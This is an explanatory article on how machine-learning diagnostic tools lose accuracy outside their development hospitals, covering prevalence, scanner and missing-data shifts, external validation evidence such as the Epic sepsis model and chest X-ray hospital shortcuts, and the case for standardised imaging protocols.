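# Machine-learning diagnostic tools and inconsistent clinical data: missing measurements, varying imaging protocols and distribution shift

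## How clinical data collection differs from benchmark data

A machine-learning diagnostic tool is a program that uses a patient's scans, laboratory results or other measurements to estimate how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Its developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients with known diagnoses, rather than writing the rules by hand, and the fitted model then gives each new patient a score. Clinics already use such tools to check retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and mammograms for cancer.

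Developers usually work with a curated collection of data. Every patient in it had the same tests, the scans came from one or a few machines, someone removed the blurred ones, and experts settled each diagnosis. In hospitals, doctors order the tests they think they need, each department sets up its scanners in its own way, and both practices change over the years. These differences can make a tool that did well in development less accurate in a hospital.

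### An invented tool and its benchmark

Suppose a team builds a tool to detect Alzheimer's disease from a FLAIR scan and a panel of blood tests. The tool, its patients and its scores are made up. FLAIR is a kind of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) that suppresses the signal from fluid so that damaged brain tissue stands out. The blood tests include one for p-tau217, a protein that *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes as a reliable predictor of amyloid, the protein deposit typical of the disease.

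A team has the records of 4,000 patients from one memory clinic, half of them with the disease. Every patient had every blood test and was scanned on the same 3-tesla scanner (tesla is a unit of magnet strength) with the same settings. The team randomly sets aside 1,000 patients as the held-out test set and fits the model to the other 3,000. Together, the two sets make a benchmark, a fixed body of data with known answers on which anyone can measure and compare models.

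A held-out test detects when a model has memorised its training patients but little else, because the random split makes the two sets alike in everything but the patients, including the scanner, the clinic and the method of diagnosis. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that the success of machine learning depends on this similarity between training and test data, and that models can fail silently when a change in how people acquire the data removes it.

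The tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 1, and the team flags every patient who scores 0.50 or more. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who are flagged. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who are not flagged. If both are 0.90, the team flags 450 of the 500 test patients who have Alzheimer's disease and 50 of the 500 who don't. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In this example, 450 of the 500 flagged patients have it, so PPV is also 0.90.

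All of these depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The compromise a team chooses is the tool's operating point. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that the right one depends on what the tool is used for. A tool that moves urgent cases up a queue needs near-perfect sensitivity but may not need high specificity, while a tool that replaces the second reader in breast screening should perform about as well as a human reader on both.

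The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random patient with the disease scores above a random patient without it. *CheXstray* (2022), a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models, explains that chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

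A tool is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 30% of the patients it gives a risk of 0.30 turn out to have the disease. A tool can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if it reported half of each patient's true risk, the patients would still be in the right order.

Accuracy, the share of all patients a tool classifies correctly, is less informative than it sounds. If 2% of people have a disease, a tool that flags nobody is 98% accurate.

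### The same tool where the disease is rare

Now a hospital installs the tool and runs it on every older patient who has a brain scan for any reason. Of these people, 2% have Alzheimer's disease. Assume for the moment that sensitivity and specificity both stay at 0.90. With prevalence π, the share of patients who have the disease,

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

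At a prevalence of π = 0.50, the positive predictive value is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90, the benchmark figure. At π = 0.02, it is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.16. Among 10,000 patients at this lower prevalence, the tool correctly flags 180 of the 200 who have the disease, but it also flags 980 of the 9,800 who don't. About five in six positive results are wrong, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.90.

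Lower prevalence also makes the model's scores miscalibrated. In the benchmark, a score of 0.90 meant odds of 9 to 1 in favour of disease. Half of those patients had the disease, so the odds before the scan were even and the evidence from the scan multiplied them by 9. In the hospital, only 2% of patients have the disease. The same evidence still produces a score of 0.90, but it raises the odds from 2 to 98 to only 18 to 98, a probability of about 0.16.

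Assuming that sensitivity stays at 0.90 was also optimistic. Memory clinics mostly see patients referred by another doctor, and Butler and colleagues warn that models built on such patients may be poorly calibrated in settings where people are at an earlier stage of the disease.

### A scanner with other settings

The hospital's scanner has a 1.5-tesla magnet and uses a different echo time, which is the delay between exciting the tissue and recording its signal. The signal fades by a factor of e^(−TE/T2), where TE is the echo time and T2 is a property of the tissue. If two tissues start out equally bright and have T2 values of 100 and 200 milliseconds, their signals fade to 43% and 66% of the starting strength after 84 milliseconds, so one looks about 1.5 times as bright as the other. After 150 milliseconds the signals have faded to 22% and 47%, and the ratio is 2.1, so the same brain shows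 considerably more contrast between the two tissues at the longer echo time.

Those two echo times are the shortest and longest that Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2023) used when they scanned volunteers for *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 Flair MR images*. They write that radiology departments often tune their protocols themselves, sometimes for the individual patient. The consensus guideline for multiple sclerosis names the types of scan that an examination should include but doesn't specify the echo time. In the public FLAIR datasets whose settings the paper lists, echo times range from 68 to 392 milliseconds, though the longest belongs to a three-dimensional sequence, which works somewhat differently. Hospitals also can't always look up the settings they used. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues,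 2026) notes that the settings stored with each scan are often incomplete or inconsistent in large archives.

What happens to the tool's scores depends on the model. The simplest case is that the new scanner adds the same amount to every score, and it is worth working through. Here are twenty patients as they would have scored on the clinic's scanner:

- Without the disease: 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.46, 0.62
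- With the disease: 0.44, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.67, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.81, 0.84

On the hospital's scanner each of them scores 0.15 more. The threshold stays at 0.50.

| | Clinic's scanner | Hospital's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Average predicted risk (true share: 0.50) | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Adding 0.15 to every score has raised the false positive rate from one in ten to four in ten but left the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Of the 100 possible pairs of a patient with the disease and a patient without it, the patient with the disease scores higher in 96, both before and after the shift. Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the scores lie relative to the threshold, so adding 0.15 to every score has the same effect on them as lowering the threshold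 to 0.35. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would miss the rise in false positives.

Roschewitz and colleagues set a threshold for a breast cancer model on one maker's mammography scanner, then ran the model on scanners from three other makers. The AUROC held up on all of them, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. On one new scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one) was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651 when the researchers rescaled the scores to match the old scanner's distribution without changing their ranking. On the other two scanners the index hardly changed, because gains in sensitivity or specificity offset losses in the other. A new scanner can also disrupt the order of the scores, which lowers the AUROC.

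### Dataset shift and its causes

The benchmark is a sample from a joint distribution p_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of the tool's inputs, x, and the diagnosis, y. The hospital's patients come from another distribution, p_use(x, y). Dataset shift means that the two distributions differ. This definition is broad and, on its own, doesn't indicate what to do about a shift, so Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort shifts by their cause. They add a third quantity, z, for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the scan measures imperfectly.

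| Shift | What changes | Example with the Alzheimer's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Population | p(z), the anatomy of the people who come in | The hospital's patients are younger, so their brains have shrunk less with age |
| Prevalence | p(y), how common the disease is | 2% of patients have the disease instead of 50% |
| Annotation | p(y given x), how people assign the label | The hospital's radiologists count milder shrinkage as disease |
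| Acquisition | p(x given z), how anatomy turns into data | A 1.5-tesla scanner with a longer echo time |

A fifth type, manifestation shift, covers a disease that shows itself differently in the anatomy of different groups of patients.

Which of these shifts can occur depends on whether the label comes from the image or the image from the disease. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Population and annotation shift are relevant when it could, as with a radiologist's reading. If the label is a laboratory result, editing the image could not have changed it, so the relevant shifts are prevalence and manifestation. Acquisition shift affects both kinds of label. Real labels can be hard to classify, since a radiology report may draw on blood tests as well as the scan.

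The right correction depends on the type of shift. If only prevalence has changed and the hospital knows its own prevalence, developers can correct for this by weighting each training case by p_use(y)/p_train(y). Under a pure population shift, a well-fitted model needs no correction, provided the training data included similar patients. The only general correction for annotation shift is relabelling. Annotation shift also occurs whenever medicine changes a reference standard, the definition or test used to decide whether a patient has the disease. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose revised criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, so the term now covers a different group of patients.

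A wrong guess about the cause of a distribution shift can waste effort. A change in the input distribution, p(x), looks much the same whether the patients or the machines have changed. In one fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and reweight the data, which helps little. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

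Butler and colleagues think that mixed shifts, in which both the patients and the images change, are more common than not in healthcare. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper on a model that reads kidney ultrasound scans, describes one. The developers ran the model on live data without showing clinicians the output, and performance dropped steeply. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, against 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Adjusting for age and side improved AUROC only slightly. Mixed shifts can also mislead a model during training. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model that is trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men and then used on scans from ordinary clinical scanners. Such a model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer.

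Curation can cause similar problems within a single dataset. Dropping poor scans has an effect like an acquisition shift, and balancing patients with and without the disease has an effect like a prevalence shift. When selection depends on the scan and the diagnosis together, as Castro and colleagues think it does in a typical curated benchmark, it can create associations that don't exist outside the dataset. If the memory clinic kept every confirmed Alzheimer's patient but accepted healthy volunteers only if their scans were sharp, blur would predict Alzheimer's disease in the benchmark. A model that used blur would then score higher on the held-out test.

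### Tests that nobody ordered

Doctors did not order the p-tau217 test for many of the hospital's patients, but the software still needs a value for it. It might use the average from the training data, which is a crude form of imputation (replacing a missing value with an estimate). Half of the training patients had Alzheimer's disease, so their average is well above a healthy person's level, and using it would make a positive result more likely for everyone without the test.

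How accurate any estimate can be depends on the missingness mechanism, the process that determines which measurements are recorded for which patients. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore that process. Let m indicate which values are recorded, x_obs be the recorded values, and x_mis be the missing values.

Values are missing completely at random if p(m | x_obs, x_mis) = p(m), meaning that the pattern of missing values, m, does not depend on the observed values, x_obs, or the missing ones, x_mis. Sterne, White and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research*, give the example of blood pressure readings lost because an automatic monitor breaks down. The patients whose readings are lost do not differ systematically from the rest.

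Values are missing at random if p(m | x_obs, x_mis) = p(m | x_obs), meaning that, given the recorded data, the pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. This condition is weaker than missing completely at random, and its name is confusing because the gaps may still follow a pattern. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) simulates blood pressure records in which the value is missing for 80% of young people without cardiovascular disease but only 10% of elderly people with it. The missing pressures are lower on average than the recorded ones, but the two have the same distribution among people of the same age group and disease status. An analyst who knows each person's age group and disease status can therefore fill the gaps without bias.

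Values are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index (BMI). Doctors are more likely to weigh patients who they can see are overweight, so between two people with otherwise identical records, the heavier one is more likely to have a recorded BMI. Results of the p-tau217 test are probably also missing not at random, if doctors order the test because of something worrying in the conversation that they don't write down.

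Rubin's paper defined "missing at random" but did not mention "missing completely at random", according to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013). Seaman and colleagues also found that later authors used "missing at random" in two senses, one about the gaps that actually occurred in a dataset and a stronger one about every pattern of gaps that could occur. The stronger sense seems more relevant to a diagnostic tool, since new patients will have new patterns of missing data.

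Researchers can't tell from a dataset alone whether its values are missing at random or not at random, because the answer depends on the missing values themselves. They can show informative missingness, where the presence or absence of a measurement itself carries information about the patient's condition. *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* (2025) found that whether clinicians had ordered a blood test after surgery was related to whether the patient had an infection, even after controlling for what was known before and during the operation. The paper concluded that the results were missing not at random, which the finding makes plausible but can't prove. Ordering habits also differ between hospitals and change over time, a problem known as missingness shift.

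People who build, buy and regulate these tools disagree about what would make one dependable when clinical data are inconsistent. Some want hospitals to collect data in a uniform way, so that the data a tool receives in use match the data it was trained on. Others would leave hospitals as they are and train models to handle the variation. A third group thinks that results from elsewhere cannot establish that a tool is dependable, and that each hospital must test it on its own patients before relying on it. Still others hold that only evidence of benefit to patients should count, however accurate a tool proves to be at any site.

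## How much accuracy is lost outside the development hospital

People on all sides of the debate accept that diagnostic models usually do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Most of the evidence comes from external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from an institution that contributed nothing to its development.

### What the reviews found

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 83 studies from 2015 to early 2021 that had tested deep learning models for reading medical images on both the developers' own data and an external set. Of the 86 models in these studies, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 models (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%), on a scale from 0 to 1. The studies used different performance measures,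 so these are not all falls in AUROC, although later papers sometimes report them as if they were.

If changing hospitals made no difference, roughly half the models would do worse on external data by chance, so 81% doing worse is good evidence of a real loss. The typical size of the loss is less certain, because the external sets were mostly smaller than the internal ones, which makes individual figures noisy, and because teams whose models failed badly elsewhere may not have published the result. Yu and colleagues advise caution about models that did better on external data, since the data may have been unrepresentative. *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson's news report on the review, mentions an external set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

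Later reviews mostly report similar results. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports a median fall in AUROC of only about 0.03, but just six studies were eligible, too few to show that models have improved. Other measures changed more. One model for detecting neck fractures on CT scans had similar sensitivity internally (85%) and externally (86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients.

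*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, reports a median AUROC of 0.81 for 40 internally validated models and 0.75 for 10 externally validated ones. The two groups contain different models, so the 0.06 difference between the medians does not measure any single model's drop in performance. The reviewers did not count as external validation five studies that had held out one centre of a large research project as a test site, because all the project's centres shared protocols and quality control.

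There is little sign that the gap between internal and external performance is closing. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, AUROCs rose slightly in internal tests and drifted down in external ones. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the trend compares different models on different patients.

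Most models are never tested on external data. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a 2026 review of models for type 2 diabetes, 11 of 47 studies included an external test. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) examined 264 studies of models that detect Parkinson's disease from brain scans, voice recordings, handwriting and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies (7.6%) had used external data, and only ten of those gave internal and external figures that could be compared directly. Performance fell in eight of the ten and rose in two. The table gives some of the figures in the review.

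| Data the model used | Measure | Development data | External data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical activity of the brain (EEG) | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Several kinds of data combined | Accuracy | 97.5% | 96.2% and 95.8% (two cohorts) |
| Markers in body fluids | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Voice | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The largest drop in accuracy was 29 percentage points, for a brain imaging model that its developers tested on scans from another dataset. Pinto Neto and Pinho decline to calculate an average loss because the results vary so much, and they are probably right. An average over ten self-selected studies would not help a hospital predict how well a tool it is about to buy will perform there.

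### A model that could recognise the hospital

The best-known case is a 2018 study of pneumonia on chest X-rays by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

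The NIH model had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Both also scored a little lower in Indiana than at the hospitals where they were trained, but the Indiana set contained only 39 images with pneumonia, so those differences could easily be due to chance. The joint model scored 0.931 on new patients from its two training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

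The joint model scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, about the same as the single-hospital models, so the 0.931 does not support pooling data. The score was higher on the mixed set because that set contains pairs of patients from different hospitals, and the hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried the label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. A model that can identify the hospital can rank most of these pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs.

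About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A model that gave every Mount Sinai image a score of 1 and every NIH image a score of 0 would therefore have a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a specificity of about 0.80 for pneumonia. Because the score has only two values, its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (counting ties as half), or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on their test set and got 0.861.

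They then checked whether a network could identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they re-examined the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model used in only one hospital could learn to treat the machine as evidence of disease.

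To show that models do exploit such differences, the team built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, new patients from both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
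| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model that performed best in internal testing performed worst in Indiana, so a team relying on the internal test would have picked the wrong model. The balanced model had the lowest internal accuracy but lost almost none of it in Indiana.

### Photographs that software rejected in Thailand

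A tool can also fail by giving no answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations from 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes and a Google system screened the photographs for eye disease. The system rejected photographs that it could not grade reliably. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 (21%), partly because many clinics had no room they could darken properly.

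A benchmark that excludes poor photographs does not show how many cases a tool will miss because it rejects images. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 0.90 on the images it accepts but rejects 21% of all images, and disease is equally common among accepted and rejected images. It then detects only 0.90 × 0.79, or about 71%, of the people with disease. A clinic can refer everyone with a rejected image to a specialist, but then the tool saves less work.

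### Sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn of it, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the first version was a penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's data into an estimate of risk, and Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

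*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged nearly one patient in five but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%). The PPV was 12%, so doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

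Part of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, a member of the Michigan team, explained the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if a hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US public health authorities and discarded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. His criticism is fair, because an alert is of little use once the doctor has started treatment. But the fall to 0.63 therefore reflects these differences in method as well as the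 model's move to Michigan.

Later tests at other hospitals gave similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the sepsis model with 922,754 patients at 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.70. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the best of them fell short of the bottom of Epic's range. (Epic has since released a second version, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested.)

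Nine of the 11 sites came from one study of a hospital network, which makes them easier to compare with each other. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% had it. A higher prevalence doesn't lower the AUROC by itself. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from everything else that is wrong with very sick patients.

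The loss of accuracy varied among Epic's other models. The company's patient deterioration index had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites, while its model for predicting death within a year scored 0.76 against Epic's 0.89. Patel and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the shortfalls, including overfitting to the development data, different patients and changes over time, but they can't tell these apart with their data.

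*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the size of a loss can depend on the way researchers calculate it. The researchers took a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a public American dataset widely used as a benchmark for intensive care, and ran it unchanged on BerlinICU, a dataset of 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Each hour the network estimated the risk that sepsis would begin within six hours. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out American patients and 0.67 in Berlin. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis, patients without sepsis set off 0.25 alarms an hour in the American data and 0.55 in Berlin.

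Some of that 0.17 difference depends on when the researchers stopped scoring patients without sepsis. They scored patients with sepsis until its onset, but patients without sepsis have no onset. Scoring them until discharge includes the last hours of the stay, when most patients are recovering and a low risk is easy to predict. Alternatively, each patient without sepsis can be given a stopping time taken from a patient with it. This change lowered the American AUROC by 0.06 and barely affected the Berlin one, so the gap shrank to 0.11. Do and colleagues prefer the larger figure because a real monitoring system would run until discharge, but either is defensible.

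The team also checked whether the model's scores predicted sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, far too early for a doctor to act on the warning. The AUROC stayed well above 0.5, the level of chance, in the American data but dropped towards it in Berlin. The team thinks the model may have learned general signs of poor health, or patterns specific to the American hospital, as well as signs of sepsis. The neural network outperformed a much simpler logistic regression in every American comparison, but in Berlin the regression matched or outperformed it for some prediction windows.

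### Tools that kept their accuracy

Another sepsis model did better. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Across 205,005 visits at four sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

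Duke may have built a better model than Epic did, but the two models also had different tasks. An emergency department sees many people with minor complaints, who are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Do and colleagues make a similar point about intensive care, where the patients without sepsis are also critically ill. Most alerts at Summa may still have been wrong despite the high AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.177 and 0.252. Sepsis is uncommon among emergency visits, which keeps this figure low.

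Commercial software for finding prostate cancer on MRI scans also lost little accuracy. Suleman and colleagues report that its AUROC fell from 0.95 in internal testing to 0.91 in external testing, its sensitivity from 96% to 95% and its specificity from 68% to 67%. A hospital using the same threshold would hardly have noticed a change. The reviewers think it helped that the developers had trained the software on data from several centres. A count like that of Yu and colleagues would still include this tool among those that declined, because it counts any fall. Their 81% therefore includes tools whose loss would make little practical difference.

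Regulatory clearance doesn't guarantee stable accuracy. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) describes FDA-cleared software for detecting neck fractures. Its sensitivity was 89.8% in one large study but about 54.9% in a later evaluation of the same algorithm in ordinary practice.

Performance sometimes rises outside the development hospital. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a 2026 review of models for an eye cancer, found three studies with external tests. On external data, the AUROC went from 0.864 to 0.931 in one study, from 0.849 to 0.861 in another and from 0.885 to 0.880 in the third. The reviewers suspect that the largest rise reflects a difference between the groups of patients. If so, the model itself didn't improve, and an apparent decline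 in another model could also reflect a difference in patients.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The difference between a model's internal and external scores usually combines the effects of several kinds of dataset shift. The internal score may also have been too high.

Patient mix alone can cause a large drop in AUROC. For the twenty patients of the invented Alzheimer's tool, the AUROC was 0.96 with their original scores from the clinic's own scanner. A second clinic might see only the harder cases, namely the five people without the disease who had the highest scores (0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.62) and the five with the disease who had the lowest (0.44, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.67). The patient with the disease scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC there would be 0.84. That loss of 0.12 is enough to count as substantial in the review by Yu and colleagues, although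 the scanner, the model and every patient's score are unchanged.

The effect of differing definitions is just as hard to isolate. The Berlin data contained no records of laboratory cultures, which the standard definition of sepsis uses as a sign that doctors suspected an infection, so the researchers instead required at least three days of antibiotics. Only 74% of the patients labelled as having sepsis in the American data had received antibiotics for that long, so the other 26% would probably not have counted as sepsis cases in Berlin. The patients also differed, with 43% of those in Berlin receiving drugs to raise their blood pressure, against 13% in the American data. The model also used indicators of which measurements were missing, and these can reflect a hospital's testing habits. Nobody knows how much of the lost accuracy each of these factors explains.

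The chest X-ray study has the same problem. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which doctors use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. But the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia as present when a report mentioned it only as a possibility. Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate is therefore partly due to its patients and partly due to the labelling, and Zech and colleagues say they can't fully explain the differences between hospitals.

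In other cases the model never had the accuracy it seems to have lost. A brain scan is a stack of many slices. If a team shuffles the slices before dividing them into training and test sets, slices from the same person end up in both, and the model can score well by recognising the person's brain. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a critique of brain imaging studies which found that dividing the data by slice inflated accuracy by roughly 26 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the worst external loss in the review. When the critics kept each person's slices together, accuracy was only about 67%. Readers can't check for this problem in 46 of the 264 Parkinson's studies, which reported how many recordings or images they used but not how many people these came from.

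Even careful teams often try many versions of a model and report the one that scored best. Some of that version's lead is luck with the particular test set, which doesn't carry over to new data, so the model scores lower at a second hospital even if that hospital is identical to the first.

Separating these causes takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Zech and colleagues had enough images to do this for the link between hospital and disease, by choosing how many pneumonia cases each hospital contributed. A team can test the effect of a definition by relabelling the same patients under both definitions, if both hospitals recorded the necessary information. Leakage is the easiest to rule out, because the developers only need to divide the data by patient. The cleanest test for acquisition is to scan the same people on both machines within a short time, so that neither the patients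 nor their diagnoses change. Hospitals rarely have a medical reason to do that, and few external validation studies include such scans.

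## The view that data collection should be made uniform

Supporters of uniform data collection want hospitals to make images from different machines as similar as they can. If the images were identical, nobody would need to scan the same people on two machines. Supporters ask for shared scan protocols, quality checks while the patient is still in the scanner, a complete record of the scanner's settings, and regular scans of phantoms, which are test objects of known content.

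The best argument for uniform data collection is that software can't restore information that a scan never captured. Suppose a brain lesion is 2 mm across and the scanner takes slices 5 mm thick. The signal at each point is an average over the thickness of the slice, so the lesion contributes at most 40% of it and looks much fainter than it would in a 1 mm slice. A smaller lesion may be indistinguishable from noise. Thinner slices solve this problem for the hospital's radiologists and for every tool it uses.

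Uniform settings also make failures easier to explain. If accuracy falls at a second hospital that uses the same protocol, investigators can rule out the protocol and look at the patients or the definition of the disease. Doctors also want consistent scans for patient care. Wattjes, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Panel Consensus Guidelines of the German Society of Neuroradiology*, call standardised acquisition a prerequisite for following multiple sclerosis consistently over time, and urge hospitals to repeat each patient's scan with the same settings.

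Quality checks catch faults while there is still time to repeat the scan. Avci and colleagues trained a program to recognise faults by adding artificial ones, such as blur from movement, to clean scans. They tested it on 148 real scans of people who had lain still or moved on instruction. The AUROC for detecting movement was 0.983, and the program passed 96% of the clean scans. Phantoms, such as a tube of fluid with a known T2, test the machine itself. If the fluid's T2 is 100 milliseconds and the scanner measures 110, the error must come from the machine or its settings.

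### What the guidelines leave open

Multiple sclerosis (MS) is a good test of how far specialists can agree on imaging protocols, because its diagnosis depends heavily on MRI and they have published protocols for years. In *Current and future role of MRI in the diagnosis and prognosis*, Rocca, Preziosa and colleagues (2024) consider standardised protocols essential in every country. The joint guideline from three expert groups, MAGNIMS in Europe and the CMSC and NAIMS in North America, does not specify the echo time. Posselt and colleagues report that the version they examined, *2021 MAGNIMS-CMSC-NAIMS consensus recommendations on the use of MRI* (2021), also omits the repetition and inversion times, two other timings that affect contrast.

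The current version, *2024 MAGNIMS-CMSC-NAIMS consensus recommendations on the use of MRI* (2025), also allows a lot of variation. One of the newer signs of MS is a lesion with an iron-containing rim, which can count only if the rim shows on two consecutive slices or in two perpendicular planes. According to Wattjes and colleagues, the guideline endorses both 0.5 mm and 3 mm slices for detecting these rims. Two consecutive slices can therefore cover 1 mm of brain at one hospital and 6 mm at another.

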